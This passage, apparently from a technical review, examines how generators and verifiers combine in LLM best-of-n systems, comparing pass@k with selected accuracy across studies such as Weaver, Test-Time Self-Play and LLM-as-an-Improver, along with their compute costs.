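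Problem difficulty mainly affected whether verifiers accepted correct solutions. A verifier often solves the problem itself and compares answers. On hard problems its own answer is more likely to be wrong, so it rejects correct solutions more often. Difficulty had no consistent relation to how often verifiers caught wrong solutions.

Upgrading the verifier from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-4o helped most on problems of medium difficulty with a weak or medium generator. It helped little on very easy or very hard problems, or with a strong generator. In those cases, neither verifier improved accuracy by more than about 10 points. A small difference between two verifiers may mean that neither helps much. The grid should include pass@1 as a "no verifier" column to show whether this is the case.

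These findings don't contradict Cobbe and colleagues, because a stronger generator can still produce the better system even if the verifier helps it less. Cobbe and colleagues also trained their verifiers on samples from the generator, while Zhou and colleagues prompted general models. The size of the effect may differ for newer models, because most of the 15 models weren't trained to reason at length, and Zhou and colleagues found that longer reasoning by the verifier changed how well it caught errors.

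### Swapping models in the geometry study

Yue and Qu replaced their 7-billion-parameter generator with a 14-billion-parameter one and kept the verifier unchanged. On the 441 geometry problems, pass@16 rose by 2.8 points, from 68.9% to 71.7%, but selected accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, from 38.0% to 38.6%. If A had stayed the same, selected accuracy would have risen by 1.5 points. The interval for the actual gain, −1.4 to 2.5 points, includes that value, so the result isn't good evidence that selection got harder, though it does make a large gain unlikely.

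On an older set of 184 hard problems, the new generator raised pass@16 from 81.9% to 85.2% and selected accuracy from 56.5% to 59.1%, so most of the extra coverage turned into correct answers. That interval also includes zero. The 14B generator's training data also differed slightly, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size.

Yue and Qu also ran a three-by-three grid on 81 of the 441 problems. They trained verifiers from three base models and tested each on pools from generators based on the same three models. The last two columns give the range over the three verifiers, with one training run each.

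| Generator | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Selected accuracy | Selection gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.9% | 80.2% | 49.4% to 59.3% | 21 to 31 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.9% | 63.0% | 37.0% to 39.5% | 24 to 26 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.4% | 43.2% | 23.5% to 24.7% | 19 to 20 points |

Llama-3-8B has the smallest selection gap but by far the lowest accuracy, so choosing a system by smallest gap would select the worst one. Changing the generator mattered much more than changing the verifier, but all three verifiers had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the grid did not test a much stronger verifier.

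The pair that looked best in the grid was Qwen3-8B as generator with a verifier trained from Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three training runs, that verifier's lead over the one trained from Qwen3-8B shrank to 0.4 points, and in one run it scored lower. Verifiers also had no clear advantage on candidates from their own base model. The difference was 1.1 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 3.0.

In another mismatch between the scores, replacing 4 of 16 Qwen3-8B candidates with candidates from Qwen2.5-7B raised pass@16 from 80.3% to 81.0% but lowered the best selector's accuracy from 59.3% to 57.9%. The replacements added a few new correct answers but displaced better candidates on other problems.

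For the verifier, training data mattered more than size. This comparison used the older hard problems and an earlier generator with a pass@16 of 79.3%. A vote weighted by an untrained 32-billion-parameter verifier reached about 48%, compared with 53.4% for the trained 7B verifier and 57.6% for a trained 32B one. The difference between the two trained sizes is uncertain because there were only 184 problems.

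### A generator trained without a verifier

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary generator with an improved one at seven levels of verifier strength. Its method trains a model separately for each target problem. One copy of Qwen3-8B invents related practice problems with tests, and another learns by solving them. The training never uses the target problem's own tests.

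The experiment used 28 LiveCodeBench problems that the untrained model solved at least once in 512 attempts, but less than 70% of the time. For each problem, the model submits eight programs, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the score is the share of accepted programs that are correct. The weakest verifier accepts every program, so the score is pass@1. The strongest verifier is the grader itself, so for the untrained model the score is pass@8.

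The trained model beat resampling, majority vote and a method that improves the prompt at every verifier strength. Its advantage was 35 points with no verifier and much smaller with strong ones. The solve rates that Yoshiyama and colleagues list for each problem imply that the untrained model has a pass@1 of about 27% and a pass@8 of about 66%. A perfect verifier would therefore add about 39 points to the untrained model, not much more than training adds without one.

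On these problems, training the generator and improving the verifier are largely substitutes. Both help the system return correct answers that the model could already produce some of the time, so doing both adds little over doing one. Training the generator to produce those answers more often can therefore shrink a large selection gap without any change to the verifier.

Neither repair helps much when correct answers are very rare. On the nine problems that the untrained model solved in at most 10% of attempts, training made almost no difference. With the strongest verifiers, training did slightly worse than resampling, which could still occasionally find a correct program.

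The method uses a lot of compute. Each training step requires 384 attempts at practice problems, and most of the improvement came in the first ten steps. Those ten steps take about 3,800 attempts for one target problem, not counting the compute needed to create the practice problems.

### How much a better verifier has achieved

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report one of the largest gains from changing only the verifier. Their system, Weaver, combines up to 33 reward models and language-model judges, each with at most 72 billion parameters. The generator, Llama 3.3 70B, generated 100 candidate answers for each question in four benchmarks of math, science and general knowledge.

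Averaging the verifiers' scores didn't work well, because the worst verifiers made the average less reliable. Weighting each verifier by its accuracy works better but normally needs many labeled answers. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted the weights directly to labels for 1% of the data, accuracy was about 20% lower than with all the labels.

Weaver estimates the accuracy of each verifier from how often the verifiers agree. It first turns every score into a yes or no and drops the least useful verifiers. Suppose a share π of all candidates is correct, and verifier i accepts correct candidates at rate $t_i$ and wrong ones at rate $f_i$. If two verifiers make their errors independently, the chance that both accept a candidate is

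$$\pi\,t_i t_j + (1-\pi)\,f_i f_j$$

Weaver can count how often each pair of verifiers agrees without using labels, and it estimates π from a small labeled sample. With enough pairs, it can find the values of t and f that fit best. It then combines the verifiers' votes on each candidate. As with a single verifier, a yes multiplies the odds that the candidate is correct by $t_i/f_i$, and a no multiplies them by $(1-t_i)/(1-f_i)$.

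The weak point is the assumption that verifiers make independent errors. If three verifiers each have t = 0.8 and f = 0.4, and their errors are independent, three yes votes multiply the odds that an answer is correct by eight. If they always make the same mistakes, three yes votes provide no more evidence than one and should only double the odds. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding verifiers helped less and less because the verifiers shared errors on hard questions.

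Here are the average results over the four benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy | Headroom recovered from majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single answer | 68.4% | −19% |
| Average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% | −16% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 0% |
| Best single reward model on a public leaderboard | 72.7% | 3% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 79% |
| Pass@100 | 91.9% | 100% |

Weaver reduced the selection gap from 19.7 points with majority vote to 4.2. This rules out lucky guesses as the explanation for most of the original gap, a reasonable concern because three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice. But a verifier can answer a multiple-choice question itself, so some of the gain may come from the other models' knowledge instead of from checking Llama's reasoning.

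Weaver also uses the small labeled sample to set the thresholds for yes and no. With a fixed threshold, average accuracy was 79%. It rose to about 84% with labels for 1% of the data and 87% with labels for 5%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried grouping questions by their share of correct candidates and fitting Weaver to each group, but calculating that share in actual use would require an answer key.

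A smaller version used Llama 3.1 8B as the generator and verifiers with at most 8 billion parameters. Weaver raised average accuracy from 57.2% with majority vote to 70.0%, close to the 71.6% that the 70B generator reached with majority vote in the same comparison. Weaver also did poorly on AIMO 2024, a harder set of competition problems where few candidates were correct. Yue and Qu found the same weakness in geometry.

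### Spending the same compute elsewhere

Running all of Weaver's verifiers on 100 candidates took 35.35 exaFLOPs per question (an exaFLOP here is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores. Running this model took 1.01 exaFLOPs per question, about 97% less, and kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy. The model was trained on 80% of the questions in each benchmark and tested on the rest, so it may do worse on a new kind of question.

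More samples would not have been a good use of that compute. Majority vote's accuracy leveled off after a few samples, while Weaver's kept improving with more. In the *Large Language Monkeys* experiments, going from 100 samples to 10,000 added less than a point of selected-answer accuracy.

Switching to a stronger generator worked nearly as well, though. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.7% on the same benchmarks with one answer per question, a point below Weaver with 100 candidates and 33 verifiers. If a better model is available, it makes sense to test it with a single sample per question before building an elaborate verifier for a weaker one.

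Yue and Qu compared compute use by multiplying a model's parameters, in billions, by the number of answers it writes. On their easier geometry problems, one answer from a 32B model took 32 units and was right 65.3% of the time. A 7B model with majority vote reached 57.5% with 28 units and needed 112 units to reach about 65%. On hard problems, the 32B model's single answer was right 50.5% of the time, better than any majority vote with a 7B model. Their best 7B system, which used 16 candidates and a trained verifier, reached 56.5%, but generating the candidates alone took 3.5 times as much compute as the 32B model's answer.

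In an early result, Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, a gain they compared to a 30-fold increase in model size. But generating 100 solutions and having the verifier check each one takes about 1,200 units of compute, roughly seven times as much as one answer from the larger model. The small system still needs much less memory, which may matter more to someone with limited hardware.

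Sample counts can also be a misleading measure of running time. In the geometry study, Qwen3-8B with 8 candidates was 7.1 points more accurate on hard problems than an older 7B system with 16. Doubling Qwen3-8B's candidates to 16 added only another 1.9 points. But Qwen3-8B writes longer solutions, and using 8 candidates instead of 16 reduced total running time by only about 20%.

These comparisons need a second grid. The first grid uses the same k for every pairing of generator and verifier, which makes their effects easy to separate. The second gives every pairing the same total compute and lets k vary, so pairings that use less compute per sample get more samples. For a real system, the best choice is the pairing with the highest selected-answer accuracy in the second grid.

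### Systems that revise or merge candidates

The two-part split of the errors assumes that the system returns one of its original candidates. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, tested a method that can also return a new one. The model first lists criteria for a correct solution, scores the candidates against them and picks a winner. If no candidate scores well, or too many judgments are uncertain, it writes three more candidates, two that correct its top choices and one that tries a different approach. After discarding duplicates and programs that fail the public tests, it chooses again between the first winner and the new candidates.

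The comparison method used repeated scoring and a tournament to select from the same pools, without writing new candidates. These are the results on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems with five initial candidates each:

| Number of problems | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one initial candidate correct | 938 | 840 |
| Solved by selection alone | 924 | 829 |
| Solved with repair | 938 | 839 |
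| Solved with repair, all initial candidates wrong | 18 | 7 |
| Missed with repair, a correct initial candidate available | 18 | 8 |

For Gemma, the final accuracy exactly equals pass@5. Someone who computed only the two scores would find a selection gap of zero and conclude that selection was perfect. In fact, the system failed on 18 problems where it already had a correct program and made up for this by solving 18 others. For a system that can write new answers, the calculation becomes

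$$\text{pass@}k - \text{accuracy} = \text{missed} - \text{recovered}$$

where "missed" is the share of problems with a correct initial candidate but a wrong final answer, and "recovered" is the share with no correct initial candidate but a correct final answer. Both shares need reporting, because their difference can be small when each is large.

Gemma's repairs solved 15% of the problems that had no correct candidate, and Qwen's solved 3%. Three more ordinary samples might also have solved some of these, so a pool of eight would be a fairer comparison than a pool of five. Repair beat selection alone in nine of the 16 combinations of two models and eight benchmarks, tied in four and lost in three. Tomihari and Ichikawa note that the runs don't establish statistical significance. On one problem, all five of Qwen's initial programs were correct, but the system still returned a wrong one.

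An unreliable repair model can do much more damage. Yue and Qu trained a 7B model to correct errors in geometry solutions and leave correct solutions alone. With four candidates per problem, it lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 71.2%, fixing five wrong answers and breaking 26 correct ones. The model had learned to solve the problem again instead of making small edits. Keeping the original answer as an option, as Tomihari and Ichikawa do, lets the system reject a bad repair.

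Other systems merge candidates. In recursive self-aggregation, a model reads small groups of its own solutions, writes a new solution from each group, and repeats this with the new solutions. No single pool sets the upper limit on accuracy, but an evaluator can grade every round and calculate its pass@1 and pass@k. If merging works, pass@1 should rise toward the first round's pass@k. If pass@k falls at the same time, merging is discarding rare correct answers.

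Song and colleagues saw that pattern in a related process, where a model verified its own answers and then trained on those it accepted. Over several rounds, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k. The benefit of verification nearly disappeared after two or three rounds, regardless of model size. They suggest that the models couldn't recognize rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones.

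### Systems that select during generation

Some systems use the verifier before any solution is complete. They generate several partial solutions, score them, drop the weakest and continue the rest. The verifier then affects which candidates exist, so pass@k no longer measures the generator alone.

Suppose a model writes 16 beginnings, of which two are sound. Each continuation of a sound beginning has a 50% chance of reaching the right answer, and continuations of the other 14 always fail. The system has enough compute for 16 complete solutions, so it can either finish every beginning once or keep four and finish each four times.

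| Method | Pass@16 |
| --- | --- |
| Finish all 16 beginnings once | 75% |
| Keep four at random | 42% |
| Keep four, always including both sound ones | 99.6% |

The generator is the same in all three rows. If a useless verifier drops both sound beginnings, every finished candidate is wrong, and the two scores indicate a failure to generate even though the verifier caused it. An evaluator can find such cases by finishing a sample of the dropped beginnings and grading them. If many reach correct answers, pruning is the problem. Running the system without pruning, with the same total compute, would show whether pruning helps overall.

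Stopping early creates a similar difficulty, because the verifier decides how many candidates each problem gets. In one of Yue and Qu's tests on hard geometry problems, the system stopped sampling once one answer had a clear lead. It used five candidates on average and was right 46.9% of the time, compared with 50.7% when it always drew four. A wrong answer with a clear lead can end the search before a correct one appears. To tell whether the generator or the verifier caused a failure, an evaluator can keep sampling past the stopping point and count how often a correct candidate turns up later.
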